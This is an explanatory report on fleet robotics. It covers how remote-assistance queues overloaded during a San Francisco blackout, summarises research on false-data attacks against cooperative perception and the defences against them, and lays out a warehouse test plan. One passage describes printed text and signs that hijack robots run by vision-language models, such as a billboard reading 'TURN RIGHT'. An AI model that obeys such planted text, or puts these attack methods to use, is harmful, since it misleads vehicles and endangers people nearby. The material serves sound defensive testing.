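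A fleet has 800 cars and ten assistants, who each take 30 seconds to answer a request for help. Each assistant can answer 120 requests an hour, so the team can answer 1,200. On a normal day, each moving car asks for help once every two hours, so the fleet makes about 400 requests an hour and the assistants are busy a third of the time. If the requests come at random moments, only about one in 400 has to wait, so the team's manager might reasonably conclude that it is too large.

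Then the power fails, and each moving car asks three times an hour. With all 800 cars moving, that would be 2,400 requests an hour, twice what the assistants can answer. At first the queue grows by 20 cars a minute. But a car that is waiting at a junction does not reach the next one, so it has no new question to ask. As more cars wait, fewer are left to send requests. The queue stops growing when the cars still moving send exactly 1,200 requests an hour, which is the case when 400 of them are moving:

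400 moving cars × 3 requests an hour = 1,200 answers an hour

The other 400 are waiting. At 1,200 answers an hour, the assistants need 20 minutes to answer 400 cars, so each car waits about 20 minutes. It then drives for another 20 minutes on average before it has to ask again.

| Requests per moving car per hour | Cars moving | Cars stationary | Time until an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 797 | About 3 | 30 seconds |
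| 1 | About 793 | About 7 | Just over 30 seconds |
| 2 | 600 | 200 | 10 minutes |
| 3 | 400 | 400 | 20 minutes |
| 6 | 200 | 600 | 30 minutes |

Overload is hard to anticipate because of the jump between the second and third rows. Requests can double from the normal level and almost nobody notices. The limit is 1.5 requests per car per hour, or 1,200 requests per hour from 800 cars, and beyond it the number of stationary cars quickly reaches the hundreds. Good service at 0.5 or even 1 request per car per hour is therefore no evidence about what happens at 3.

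In the last three rows, the assistants give 1,200 answers an hour whether 200 or 600 cars are standing still. If the control room displays only this rate, a severe overload looks the same as a mild one. The number of cars waiting and the age of the oldest request are better measures of overload.

The queue also builds faster than people tend to react. About 160 cars are waiting ten minutes after the power cut, and about 370 after 55 minutes. Waymo's suspension came about 55 minutes after requests rose, and the same delay would have let the queue in this invented fleet grow almost to its full size. Even if the lights came back and requests immediately fell to 0.5, the assistants would need 27 minutes to clear the 400 waiting cars.

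The results on real streets would probably be worse than in this calculation. A stopped car is an unusual obstacle, so the cars it blocks may ask for help too. If this raises requests from three to six an hour per moving car, another 200 cars stop. If requests are answered in the order they arrive, a car blocking an ambulance waits 20 minutes like all the others. According to SFCTA, Waymo has since introduced a form of triage, which sorts problems by urgency.

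### Adding staff

To handle three requests per car per hour, the invented fleet would need more than 20 assistants instead of ten, and most of them would have nothing to do on a normal day. Companies avoid this expense by sharing assistants between cities. Suppose ten cities have 800 cars each and share 100 assistants, who can give 12,000 answers an hour. If a blackout raises one city's requests from 400 an hour to 2,400, the other nine still send only 3,600, and nobody waits for long. The blackout city could send up to 8,400 requests an hour before a queue formed.

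But if one city does overload the shared team, cars in the other nine also wait. Sharing also doesn't help if requests rise in all ten cities at once, for example after a faulty software update.

The published figures suggest that something other than the total number of assistants limited Waymo's response in December. Seventy assistants, about the number on duty in February 2026, could have answered 7,000 requests in 50 minutes if each answer had taken 30 seconds. That is one request for every dark signal Waymo says its cars crossed, though Waymo describes such requests as occasional. Either the answers took much longer than 30 seconds, or fewer assistants were free for San Francisco, or the cars sent many requests about other things. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and an outsider cannot tell which is right without the request log.

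Waymo's director of product management told the city's supervisors in March 2026 that the company analyses demand in detail and can add assistants when needed, KQED reports. A colleague could not say how many extra staff the company had hired for surges. An assessor should ask how many answers the assistants can give an hour at most, and how long it takes to bring in more people. In the invented fleet, about 380 cars would already be waiting if extra assistants took an hour to arrive.

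Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University and Missy Cummings of George Mason University want regulators to check this before fleets grow further. In a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail, they argue that companies should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size. SFMTA also asks for emergency plans that match the size of the fleet. Fleet size matters because 400 stationary cars block more streets than 40, even if the staff grows in proportion and the queue gets no longer.

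### A blackout flag for the whole fleet

Waymo's main remedy was to have its cars request fewer confirmations. It had introduced the requests as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked well enough in smaller outages. Confirming one car's decision at a dark junction takes a few seconds and may prevent a mistake, but simultaneous requests from hundreds of cars created the backlog.

Waymo's filing describes two changes. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly rise, so that they can act sooner. In the invented fleet, acting after ten minutes instead of 55 would leave about 160 cars waiting rather than 370. Waymo can also flag a region as having a blackout and send that flag to its cars. Cars that then come to dark traffic lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to a Waymo manager quoted in Wang (2026), *San Francisco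 leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.

If the flag reaches every car and cuts each car's requests from three an hour back to 0.5, the assistants are again busy for only a third of their time. Any car that does not receive the flag keeps asking three times an hour, so the queue clears only if the flag reaches more than 60% of the fleet. A mobile network weakened by the same power cut might not reach that many cars.

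The whole fleet also shares the flag, so it belongs in the inventory with the maps and the software. If the flag is missing, the cars request help as often as before and the old queue returns, which staff will soon notice. If it is set by mistake, or stays on after the power returns, the error is harder to see. Cars can still obey any green or red light they detect, but occasionally a car will fail to detect a working light, for instance because of low sun, and classify it as dark. The car might otherwise have asked an assistant, who could have noticed the error, but with the flag on it treats the junction as a four-way stop and may drive out in front of traffic that has a green light.

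In another invented example, 800 cars each pass 20 working traffic lights an hour and mistake one in 100,000 for a dark one, so a mistake happens about once every six hours. A flag left on ten hours too long would let one or two of these mistakes through without a human check. That risk may be acceptable to keep hundreds of cars moving in a real blackout, but there is no reason to accept it when the lights are working. The flag should therefore cover as small an area as possible and expire unless someone renews it. Waymo's filing gives no details of who sets the flag, what evidence they need, or when it ends.

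An operator can also reduce requests by taking cars off the road in advance. In November 2026 Waymo announced that it would pause its rides in the San Francisco Bay Area before a stormy Thanksgiving week, as ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports. In the invented fleet, more than half of the 800 cars would have to be off the road for ten assistants to cope with three requests per car per hour. Cars don't have to make any new judgements at junctions if they are withdrawn early, but the operator needs a forecast, which nobody had for the substation fire.

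## Testing shared perception against false data

Staff who leave a blackout flag on by mistake send false data to their own fleet, and someone who controls a robot or a camera can do the same on purpose. The harm depends on how the receiving robots respond. A forklift that receives a false report of a person in another aisle carries on as before. But if a camera stops reporting a worker walking towards a blind corner, the forklift may reach the corner at full speed. A useful test therefore follows the false data from the message to the robot's movement.

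### An attacker with a valid identity

A threat model describes what an attacker controls, knows and wants. Most research on false data in cooperative perception uses a threat model in which the attacker controls one participant and alters the data it sends. The participant has a valid identity and signs its messages correctly, so authentication does not stop the attack. The attacker cannot break the encryption or change other participants' messages. In a warehouse, the compromised participant could be a vehicle with hacked software or a ceiling camera that a dishonest technician can reach.

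Many studies also assume that the attacker knows the receiver's perception model. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang and colleagues consider this assumption natural when all vehicles run the same model, because the attacker can inspect its own copy. Many robot fleets also run the same model on every robot. The attacker still does not know what the receiver's sensors are currently measuring, and must prepare each false message within one sensor cycle of 50 to 100 milliseconds.

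### Inventing and erasing objects

*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, which Zhang and colleagues presented at a security conference in 2024, is an early comparison of the three kinds of fusion. They chose 300 scenes from OPV2V, a public collection of simulated drives, for inventing an object and 300 for erasing one. Each scene had three to five connected vehicles, including one attacker and one victim, and the invented or erased object was less than 30 metres from the victim.

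| Fusion | Attacker invented an object | Attacker erased an object |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Intermediate | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Late | 98.7% | 0.3% |

In late fusion, a sender can add objects to its own list but can't delete them from another sender's, so the receiver keeps any object that at least one honest vehicle reports. In early fusion, forging plausible lidar points is easier when the attacker is close to the chosen spot and the honest vehicles are far away. Feature maps have to obey fewer physical rules than lidar points, and the receiver's network combines them before detecting objects, so a false map can also cancel what other vehicles have contributed.

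For fleets that share lists of detected objects, as most do, the 0.3% is reassuring only if an uncompromised sensor can also see the object. At the blind corner in the warehouse, only one ceiling camera can see the worker, so an attacker who controls that camera can hide the worker by leaving them out of its list. An attacker can also make an object appear in the wrong place in late fusion, because a receiver that merges overlapping boxes may keep the false box and discard the correct one.

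The researchers also recorded eight scenes with three lidar-equipped cars at Mcity, a mock town for testing connected vehicles. They later added the attacks to the recordings and passed the results to Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. In one scene, a car was turning right at a green light. With early fusion, the attack produced a ghost car in 76% of the frames over five seconds, and Apollo stopped the turning car to let the ghost pass. In another, a car was pulling out of a parking space while a second car approached from behind. The attack hid the approaching car for the first 45 frames. It failed in the last five, but by then it was too late, and Apollo reported a collision. These stops and collisions happened in software, in scenes the researchers had designed to be hazardous. They show that such outcomes are possible, but not how often they would occur in traffic.

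### Attacks that are harder to notice

Early attacks on feature maps needed large changes, which a simple check for absurd values could catch, but later attacks made the changes smaller. *From Threat to Trust* (Wang, Muller and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called SOMBRA that exploits attention, the mechanism many fusion networks use to weight each participant's feature map at each place. SOMBRA alters the attacker's map so that the receiver's network gives it more weight than the honest participants' maps.

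On the OPV2V dataset, the SOMBRA attack erased a randomly chosen object in more than 97% of frames with three of the four fusion methods, and in about 78% with the fourth. The attacker received data only from the victim. Adding more honest participants helped little. In a simulated traffic jam with 50 connected vehicles, an attacker using a moderate attack strength got more than 90% of the attention, compared with the 2% it would have had if attention were shared equally. One fusion method missed less than 2% of the objects in this jam without an attack but all of them during one, so good accuracy in normal operation does not show that a method resists false data.

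Another weakness of the early attacks was that they produced many false detections that were easy to notice. *Pretend Benign* (Lin, Pan and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by placing errors where the victim's own view is poor. These places tend to be far from the victim, however. In an example that Zhang and colleagues examined, the nearest error was more than 20 metres away, where it would rarely change how the car drives.

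False data can also delay perception. In *CP-FREEZER*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) sent data that slowed the receiver's processing. On their vehicle testbed, one frame took more than three seconds to process, over 90 times as long as normal. A car at 50 km/h covers about 42 metres in three seconds. To catch this failure, a test needs to check the age of detections as well as their accuracy, because every object in a delayed frame may be correct.

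A fleet that mixes sensor types and models can still be vulnerable to false data, even though the attacker can no longer study its own copy of the victim's software. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested this in *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks* (2026), using five methods that translate one vehicle's feature maps for another vehicle's network. They trained the attack in advance on a substitute model and had no access to the victim's model during the attack. With one translation method, average precision, a standard accuracy score with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.899 to 0.063. With another, which sends only codes from a fixed list, it was still 0.709 under attack. The attack also worked on recordings from real cars and roadside sensors. In the main experiments, however, the substitute came from the same family as the victim's model, so the attacker still knew something about it.

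All these attacks used a single dishonest participant, but He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GLST*, simulated up to four. Receivers often judge a participant by how well its data agree with the others' data, so several similar false contributions can look like a consensus. This happened in the simulations even though the attackers did not coordinate. He, Wang and colleagues also point out that systems that save bandwidth by sending only the most informative parts of a feature map can give priority to false data that look informative, and leave the receiver less overlapping data to compare.

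### How half a metre becomes a lane change

In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang and colleagues shifted the positions of real cars in the shared data by at most half a metre per frame, without adding or removing any cars. The shifts were too small for most existing defences to detect.

Such a shift matters because later stages of the system extrapolate from it. A tracker links detections across successive frames to estimate each object's speed, and a predictor uses that estimate to project the object's future position. Suppose the reported position of a car in the next lane drifts sideways by half a metre over one second. The tracker estimates a sideways speed of 0.5 metres per second, and the predictor adds another metre over the next two seconds, so the predicted position is 1.5 metres off. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres of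 space on each side, so the car still appears to be in its lane but about to leave it.

The researchers measured a similar growth in error. Shifts of up to 0.5 metres per frame led to a tracking error of about 1.4 metres and an average prediction error of roughly three to five metres over the next two seconds. The other car's predicted path came within three metres of the victim, close enough to trigger emergency braking, in up to half of the simulated scenes but only 7 to 11% of scenes recorded with real vehicles.

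Both results come from replayed drives, in which the victim cannot react. The researchers also ran a closed-loop simulation, in which the victim's braking and steering change what its sensors measure next. In 9 of 12 runs, the victim braked for a car that was staying in its own lane. On average, it lost about half its speed within a second. In another ten runs, the attack made a stopped car in the victim's lane appear to be outside it. In four of these runs, the victim braked late, with less than 1.5 seconds left before a collision instead of 2.6. In the worst case, it was still driving at 22 km/h with 0.1 seconds left.

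Because there were few runs, the 95% confidence intervals for such scenes are wide, at about 47 to 91% for needless braking and 17 to 69% for late braking. The attacker was also the victim's only partner, so no honest vehicle could contradict it. Honest vehicles might not have helped much, because in single-frame tests their presence nearby weakened the shift only slightly.

### Why one frame is the wrong thing to score

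Researchers usually score a detector frame by frame. They count a detection as correct if the area its box shares with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. If an attacker moves the box of a 1.8-metre-wide car sideways by half a metre, this ratio is 1.3 / 2.3, or 57%, so the detection counts as correct in every frame in which the attack succeeds.

Averaging over all objects also hides the loss of a single one. With one of the fusion methods, SOMBRA erased the chosen car in 99.6% of frames, but average precision fell only from 0.91 to 0.90 because the receiver still detected nearly everything else. That small drop doesn't reflect the danger if the missing car was about to cross the receiver's path.

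A frame-by-frame score can also exaggerate the danger. Trackers usually keep track of an object for a short time after it disappears, so losing it for a single frame may have no effect. SOMBRA chose its targets separately for each frame, so the 99.6% does not measure how long a particular car would stay hidden. A ghost car three lanes away can count as a successful attack without causing any vehicle to brake. The better measure is how the robot's movement differs between two runs of the same scene, one with the false data and one without.

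### Errors that honest vehicles pass on

In *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to many vehicles at once. They simulated an hour of traffic with 1,870 vehicles, of which 374 (20%) sent false messages. Another 150 adjusted their speed in response to the messages they received. The researchers wrote 76 kinds of false message in nine groups, such as wrong positions, wrong speeds and vehicles that did not exist. They ran each group separately, then all nine together, and compared the results with those from a run without attacks.

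In one case, a stationary vehicle reported a speed of 46 metres per second. The vehicle behind it accelerated and hit it two seconds later at about 24 km/h. False speeds had the largest effect, with 105 collisions compared with 66 in the run without attacks. The other attack groups had between 60 and 76. If collisions occur at random, a total of 66 will vary by about eight from run to run, so only the rise to 105 is clearly larger than chance variation. Because the researchers used one scenario and fixed random seeds, they could not measure this variation.

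With all nine groups active, there were again 66 collisions, but the number of near misses, meaning encounters with less than 1.5 seconds to a collision, rose from 794 to 859. An assessor who counted only collisions would have concluded that the false messages had no effect.

The experiment also showed how an error spreads. A stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating, and the vehicle behind it began to move. That vehicle accurately reported its own movement, which caused a third vehicle to start too. The third vehicle reacted only to accurate messages, so checking the data it received would not have revealed anything false. A test that monitored only the first receiver would not detect this spread.

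These vehicles were easier to mislead than most robots because the researchers switched off the simulator's safe-distance rule whenever a vehicle was following a message. The vehicle then did not brake for the obstacle in front of it, whereas a forklift with a working safety scanner would. The collision figures therefore apply to vehicles that follow messages unconditionally, and the chain of reactions is the more useful result for a fleet.

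### Honest errors of the same size

Accidental errors can have the same effects. If a vehicle's estimate of its own heading is off by one degree, every object it reports 30 metres away shifts sideways by about half a metre, which is the limit that Zhang and colleagues set for their attacker. The shift grows as the object moves away from the sender, so the receiver's tracker registers a sideways movement that does not exist. A late message also puts a walking person in the wrong position unless the receiver corrects for the delay, and a wrong clock has the same effect.

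Errors mainly affect the receiver when they persist. If positions jump randomly by 20 centimetres from frame to frame, the tracker averages out most of the error. A tilted camera or a wrong heading shifts every frame in the same direction, as an attacker would. *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (2026) notes that designers can often predict faults such as lost messages better than attacks. But the robot responds to the same wrong data in the same way whatever the cause, so one set of tests can cover both faults and attacks.

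Ordinary noise does not protect a fleet from attackers either. In their 2024 experiments, Zhang and colleagues delayed half of the frames by 100 milliseconds and added position errors of up to 20 centimetres. The attacks worked almost as well as before. When they dropped 10% of the messages, a rate that other researchers consider barely acceptable, the success rate fell by 10 to 20% but stayed above 60%.

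### Shared maps and misleading signs

Robots that map a building together have to recognize where their maps overlap. In a warehouse, two aisles with identical racks can produce a false match, which joins the maps in the wrong place. *DARE-SLAM* (2021) describes the usual protection, in which the software checks whether the two scans fit geometrically, then whether the match agrees with the robot's own measured movement and with earlier matches. According to *Sybil-Resilient Multi-Drone Exploration of Indoor and Confined Spaces* (2026), rejecting matches that contradict each other works well against look-alike places and faulty sensors.

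*Who Went Where When on the Lunar Surface* (2026) shows that methods that reject individual measurements for disagreeing with the rest are vulnerable to rovers that send a coherent false path. One attacker can also pose as several robots and confirm its own false data.

A false map can do harm before the system corrects it. In a simulation in *Partition-Tolerant and Byzantine-Tolerant Decision-Making for Distributed Robotic Systems* (2022), eight robots mapped a town and two of them sent false maps. The false parts could appear in the merged map until enough honest robots had mapped the same area. A test should therefore measure how long a false entry lasts and whether a robot can use it to navigate during that time. It should also cover real objects missing from the map. In *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (2026), an attacker hid what was really there by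 replacing part of a shared map with an ordinary object.

A robot can be misled without any false message if it plans its actions with a vision-language model, a neural network that processes images and text together. The model may treat written text that the camera picks up as an instruction. *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala et al., 2026) tested 20 printed texts on sorting robots in three scene arrangements and found the robots clearly vulnerable. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) studied systems of several robots, but passed the text directly to the model instead of having a camera read it. Real cameras misread some signs, so its success rates are an upper limit.

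Such a sign works without a valid identity or access to the network. If all 60 vehicles from one maker use the same model, the sign may affect each one that drives past. As with the shifted map, comparing the vehicles would not reveal the problem.

Robots must obey real signs, so they cannot simply be taught to ignore all text. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) tested both misleading text and genuine signs in edited street photographs. Instructed to drive ahead, an unprotected model turned right because a billboard displayed an arrow and the words "TURN RIGHT". It also drove past a "Road Closed" sign. A warehouse test should likewise include genuine notices, such as one that closes an aisle, and count how often the robots disobey them.

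### A test plan for the warehouse

None of the driving experiments took place in a warehouse, most were simulations, and the researchers tested open academic software rather than commercial products, so their success rates do not transfer to 100 forklifts. The integrator can still use their methods, without building an attack, by changing the incoming data just before the vehicle's software merges them with its own. This shows what the vehicle would do if an attack or a fault changed the data in the same way. How easily someone could cause such a change matters only if the test shows that it is dangerous.

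The integrator should begin with scenes in which shared data determine a vehicle's speed. Suppose a forklift approaches a blind corner at 2 metres per second. It reacts within 0.3 seconds and then slows by 1 metre per second every second, so it needs 2.6 metres to stop. A worker steps out from behind a rack 1.5 metres ahead and stands still. If the ceiling camera has reported the worker, the forklift has already slowed to 1 metre per second and stops within 0.8 metres. If the report is missing, the safety scanner still triggers the brakes, but the forklift hits the worker at about 1.5 metres per second. The scanner works correctly in both cases, but it can prevent the collision only if the camera's report has already slowed the forklift.

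The integrator then runs each scene once with correct data and once with each of the changes below. The values are starting points that the integrator should adapt to the site.

| Change | Values to try | Honest cause | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person missing | For 0.5, 1 and 3 seconds | Blocked camera | Speed at the corner, smallest distance to the person |
| Person invented | At one crossing, then at several | Two reports that fail to merge | Needless stops, number of vehicles held up |
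| Position shifted | 0.1 to 1 metre, constant or growing | Tilted camera, wrong map | Start of braking, time to collision |
| Data late | 0.1 to 3 seconds | Busy network, wrong clock | Start of braking, age of the data in use |
| False entry in the map | Until a second vehicle passes | False match between aisles | Time until correction, vehicles that used the entry |
| Sign in view | Misleading and genuine | Old notice left on a wall | Wrong turns, ignored closures |

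Time to collision is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the vehicle approaches it. Gaber and colleagues used a limit of 1.5 seconds, which comes from road traffic. The forklift in the example needs as much distance to stop as it would cover in 1.3 seconds without braking. A limit of 1.5 seconds would leave a margin of only 0.2 seconds, so the warehouse should choose a higher one.

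Each scene also needs a compromised share, the fraction of participants that send false data. Only the participants near the scene matter, so a figure for the whole fleet is not very informative. Suppose three vehicles can detect the same worker. If 5 of the 100 vehicles in the fleet are compromised at random, the chance that these include at least two of the three is about 0.6%. If a malicious update compromises all 60 vehicles from one maker, the chance is about 65%. The integrator should therefore test with one false source among several honest ones, then with a local majority compromised, and finally with every vehicle that runs the same software compromised. Where only one camera covers a corner, a single false source is the worst case. A compromised fleet manager needs separate tests because it could send false orders directly.

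The number of runs needed depends on what causes the false data. For honest errors, the integrator can draw their size and timing at random from the site's own records. If 300 such runs end without a dangerous approach, the true rate of dangerous approaches is probably below 1%, at 95% confidence. That calculation does not apply to an attacker, who will pick the moment when the vehicle reacts worst. For attacks, the integrator should search for that moment, for example by repeating a scene and starting the false data a tenth of a second later each time, and report the worst result rather than the average.

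Most of these runs have to take place in simulation, where nobody gets hurt. The integrator should then repeat the worst ones in the building with a dummy in place of the worker, since a simulated floor, camera or network may differ from the real one. Running each scene in the simulator with the safety scanner off helps show how far the shared data can mislead the vehicle, and repeating it with the scanner on helps show how much of that the scanner catches. Each result applies only to the software version tested, so the integrator should repeat the worst scenes before an update goes out to all the vehicles.

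## Choosing defences for shared perception

Once such tests have shown which false data change a vehicle's movement, the integrator can choose defences. The first is usually digital signatures. The operator gives each vehicle and camera a certificate, a digital document that ties its identity to a signing key, and receivers reject any message without a valid signature. This blocks radio messages from outsiders. It also gives every participant a fixed identity, so the operator can revoke the certificate of one that misbehaves.

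But a valid signature does not protect against a participant that falsifies its data before signing it, or against a camera that a forklift has knocked out of alignment. A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor, can confirm that a participant is running unaltered software, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it requires dedicated hardware and adds too much delay for real-time sharing. It also would not correct the misaligned camera, because that camera's software is unaltered.

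### Comparing a report with what others see

A receiver can check whether a report fits its own measurements and those of others. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang et al.) describes one such check, called collaborative anomaly detection (CAD). Each car builds a flat map of its surroundings from its own lidar. It removes the points that lie on the ground or off the road, groups the rest into objects, and marks each area as free, occupied or unknown. Areas behind an obstacle or more than 50 metres away are marked unknown. The car broadcasts this occupancy map with an estimate of how each object is moving, so receivers can correct for delays.

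The receiver then compares the maps. Where two cars disagree about whether an area is free or occupied, the receiver relies on its own map if it can see the area, and otherwise treats the area as unknown. Finally, it compares the merged map with the objects found by shared perception. A car detected in a free area may be fake, and an occupied area with no detected object may contain one that an attacker has erased.

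CAD needs at least one honest vehicle that can see the area being checked. In the simulated scenes, the honest vehicles' maps covered 99.9% of the area within 10 metres of the victim and 95.6% within 30 metres. Where a single camera covers a blind corner, there is no second view to check its data against.

According to the abstract, CAD detected 91.5% of attacks with a false positive rate of 3%, but the detailed results for the simulated scenes are less favourable. CAD raised an alarm at the attacked spot in 81 to 84% of cases, depending on the attack, with false positive rates between 2.0 and 5.6%. It detected 78.4% of invented pedestrians, but with 14.5% false positives, because a person covers so little ground that ordinary map errors can look similar. The pedestrian results are more relevant to a warehouse, which would need to protect people above all.

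The whole check took 92 milliseconds on a computer in a car, just within one lidar cycle. Each map is about 10 kilobytes, so sending ten a second requires 0.8 Mbit/s per car, about 30 times the data rate of the object lists in the late-fusion recordings described earlier. In the recorded scenes from the mock town, the alarm came at least 1.5 seconds before the collision or hard braking. CAD does not determine what the car should do next. It can identify the attacker by majority vote only if honest cars outnumber dishonest ones.

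### Finding the dishonest participant

ROBOSAC, a method from 2023, looks for a group of partners that the receiver can trust. The receiver first detects objects using only its own sensors. It then fuses its data with data from a random group of partners and compares the two results. If they differ too much, it tries another group. The method assumes that the receiver's own data are correct and that the receiver knows roughly how many partners are dishonest.

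Sampling can take many attempts, each requiring another round of fusion and detection. If one of five partners is dishonest, only one of the five possible groups of four is honest, so the receiver needs five attempts on average. If two are dishonest, only one of the ten possible groups of three is honest, so it needs ten. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports measured averages of 4.9 and 10.4 attempts per frame in these two cases, and 46 in the worst frame.

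MATE, from 2025, instead keeps a trust score for each participant. It tracks objects over time, works out which participants should be able to see each one, and lowers the score of any participant whose detections disagree with the others'. Honest participants therefore have to be in the majority where views overlap. The method suits persistent errors, such as those of a tilted camera, but an attacker can earn a good score before sending false data. In a simple version, the score is (agreements + 1) / (agreements + disagreements + 2), so a camera with 98 agreements and no disagreements scores 0.99. A single false report, which could hide a worker, lowers that score only to 0.98.

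Fleets that share feature maps can compare the maps directly. LUCIA, from the same paper as the SOMBRA attack, measures how far each participant's map is from the others' and gives outliers less weight in the fusion. MADE leaves out one participant at a time and uses a neural network trained on honest data to check whether the resulting change in the fused map looks normal. The extra computation grows with the number of participants. Both methods assume that honest maps resemble each other more than they resemble false ones.

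That assumption can fail when there are several attackers. In simulated traffic, He and colleagues tested two of these defences and their own, GLST, against the stealthy *Pretend Benign* attack. The table gives average precision, which was 0.91 without an attack.

| Defence | 1 attacker | 2 attackers | 3 attackers | 4 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| ROBOSAC | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
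| LUCIA | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| GLST | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

LUCIA was the best defence against one attacker but was nearly useless against two, when its average trust scores for honest participants (0.68) and attackers (0.62) were too close to tell them apart. ROBOSAC did worse against one attacker than against two. It scored 0.74 against a cruder attack by a single participant, so the stealthy attacker may have changed too little to fail ROBOSAC's comparison.

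GLST measures how much each participant's whole map differs from the others', how much it deviates at places where the receiver detects something but cannot classify it confidently, and how closely its overall pattern resembles the receiver's own map. A weighted sum of these three measures determines how much each participant contributes to the fusion. GLST needs no extra messages or repeated sampling, although He and colleagues give no processing time. It assumes that the receiver's own data are correct and relies heavily on the receiver's own map, which contains little information about places the receiver cannot see.

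Yu and colleagues drop the assumption that the receiver is trustworthy, since an attacker could also disturb the receiver's lidar. Their method, pseudo-random Bayesian inference (PRBI), uses the last accepted frame as its reference. When a new frame differs too much, the receiver divides the participants into two groups, runs detection for each group, and compares the results with the reference. Every member of a group that passes gets a credit.

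The share of passes shows how many participants are dishonest. A random group has a one in two chance of leaving out a particular attacker, and a one in four chance of leaving out two. With k attackers, the chance is about 1/2ᵏ, so the receiver can calculate

k ≈ log₂(1 / share of passes)

If a quarter of the checks pass, there are probably two attackers. PRBI uses the credits to estimate which two participants are most likely to be the attackers, puts them in one group for the next frame and everyone else in the other, and repeats these steps until the estimate settles. The method needs a correct first frame and at least one honest participant.

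With five vehicles, PRBI needed 2.5 extra checks per frame on average, compared with 7.1 for ROBOSAC. It found every attacker, but in one setting it also excluded 6% of the honest vehicles. In one typical test, an attack cut average precision from 80.7% to 17.0%, and PRBI restored it to 68.9%. A car using only its own sensors scored 56.4%, so PRBI preserved about half the benefit of sharing. Yu and colleagues say in their abstract that precision recovered to 79.4–86.9% of its level before the attack, but in their results these percentages are the share of the lost precision that PRBI recovered. The estimate settles more slowly in larger groups, taking about 100 frames with 15 vehicles (10 seconds at ten frames a second) and up to 500 frames with 20 (50 seconds).

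PRBI's main weakness is its measure of change. It divides the number of objects that match between two frames by the number of distinct objects across both. Unattacked frames scored about 0.8, and the receiver treats scores below 0.35 as suspicious. If a frame shows ten objects and an attacker erases one from the next, the score is 9/10, so the attack passes the check. Erasing one object does serious harm if that object is a worker in front of a forklift, although Yu and colleagues argue that attacks which change so little do not.

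### Detecting a shift of half a metre

The attack that moves a real car by at most half a metre per frame exploits the same weakness. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* tests this attack against existing defences and its own, PoseGuard. It sets each alarm threshold so that 5% of attack-free cases trigger an alarm, so a defence that raised alarms at random at that rate would also flag 5% of attacks.

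| Defence | Attacks detected in simulated scenes | Attacks detected in scenes recorded with real vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| CAD | 5 to 13% | 6 to 7% |
| LUCIA | 5 to 9% | 4% |
| MADE | 7 to 8% | 6% |
| PoseGuard | 58 to 84% | 49 to 53% |

ROBOSAC and MATE detected no more than 5% of the shifts, even in a separate test with shifts of up to two metres. CAD detected 47 to 73% of those larger shifts in simulation. Smaller shifts are harder for CAD to detect because a real car shifted sideways by half a metre covers only about two square metres of ground that other vehicles may see as free, compared with about eight for an invented car. Two square metres is close to the disagreement that CAD must tolerate between maps from honest vehicles. LUCIA fails because it averages over the whole feature map. The shift alters only about 50 of the map's roughly 140,000 locations, so the attacker's trust score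 fell only from 0.509 to 0.494.

The abstract's figures, 80% for PoseGuard and 11% for the best existing defence, come from tests with one fusion method on simulated data, in which the attacker knew the victim's prediction model. The range of 58 to 84% covers three fusion methods and several levels of attacker knowledge, but it also comes only from simulated data. Results from real recordings are a better guide to what a fleet could expect, and PoseGuard missed about half the attacks in those tests.

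PoseGuard selects the objects that matter for driving, which are those whose predicted path comes close to the vehicle's own. One way to find them is to move each object by half a metre and check whether the driving decision would change. For each selected object, PoseGuard compares the fused detection with the one from the vehicle's own sensors and skips the object if they agree. If they disagree, it crops each participant's feature map to a small area around the object and measures how much the crops differ. This takes less than five milliseconds. The comparison works only if an honest participant has useful data about the same place.

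The attacker can also evade PoseGuard with a weaker attack that still often works. The full-strength attack multiplies its false features by up to three to outweigh the honest participants, and PoseGuard mainly detects that amplification. When the researchers removed the amplification in tests with larger shifts, PoseGuard detected only 9 to 15% of simulated attacks. The unamplified attack moved the object to roughly the intended place in 42 to 68% of cases, compared with 75 to 94% at full strength. The researchers did not test PRBI or GLST against these shifts, and they leave open what a vehicle should do after an alarm.

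### Counting false alarms

Even a 3% false positive rate can produce many false alarms, because lidar perception typically processes ten frames a second. If 3% of frames with no attack raised an alarm, independently of each other, each vehicle would have 0.03 × 10 × 60 = 18 false alarms a minute. No operator could investigate them all, and a robot that braked for each one would make little progress.

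An obvious way to reduce false alarms is to react only after three alarms in a row. If false alarms are independent between frames, the chance of three in a row is 0.03³, or 0.000027. At 36,000 frames an hour, a vehicle would still have about one false alarm an hour, and a fleet of 100 would have about 100. Waiting for two more frames also takes 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres. The rule makes attacks harder to detect too. If a defence recognizes an attack in 58% of frames, again independently, it will recognize the attack in all three of a given set of consecutive frames only about 20% of the time.

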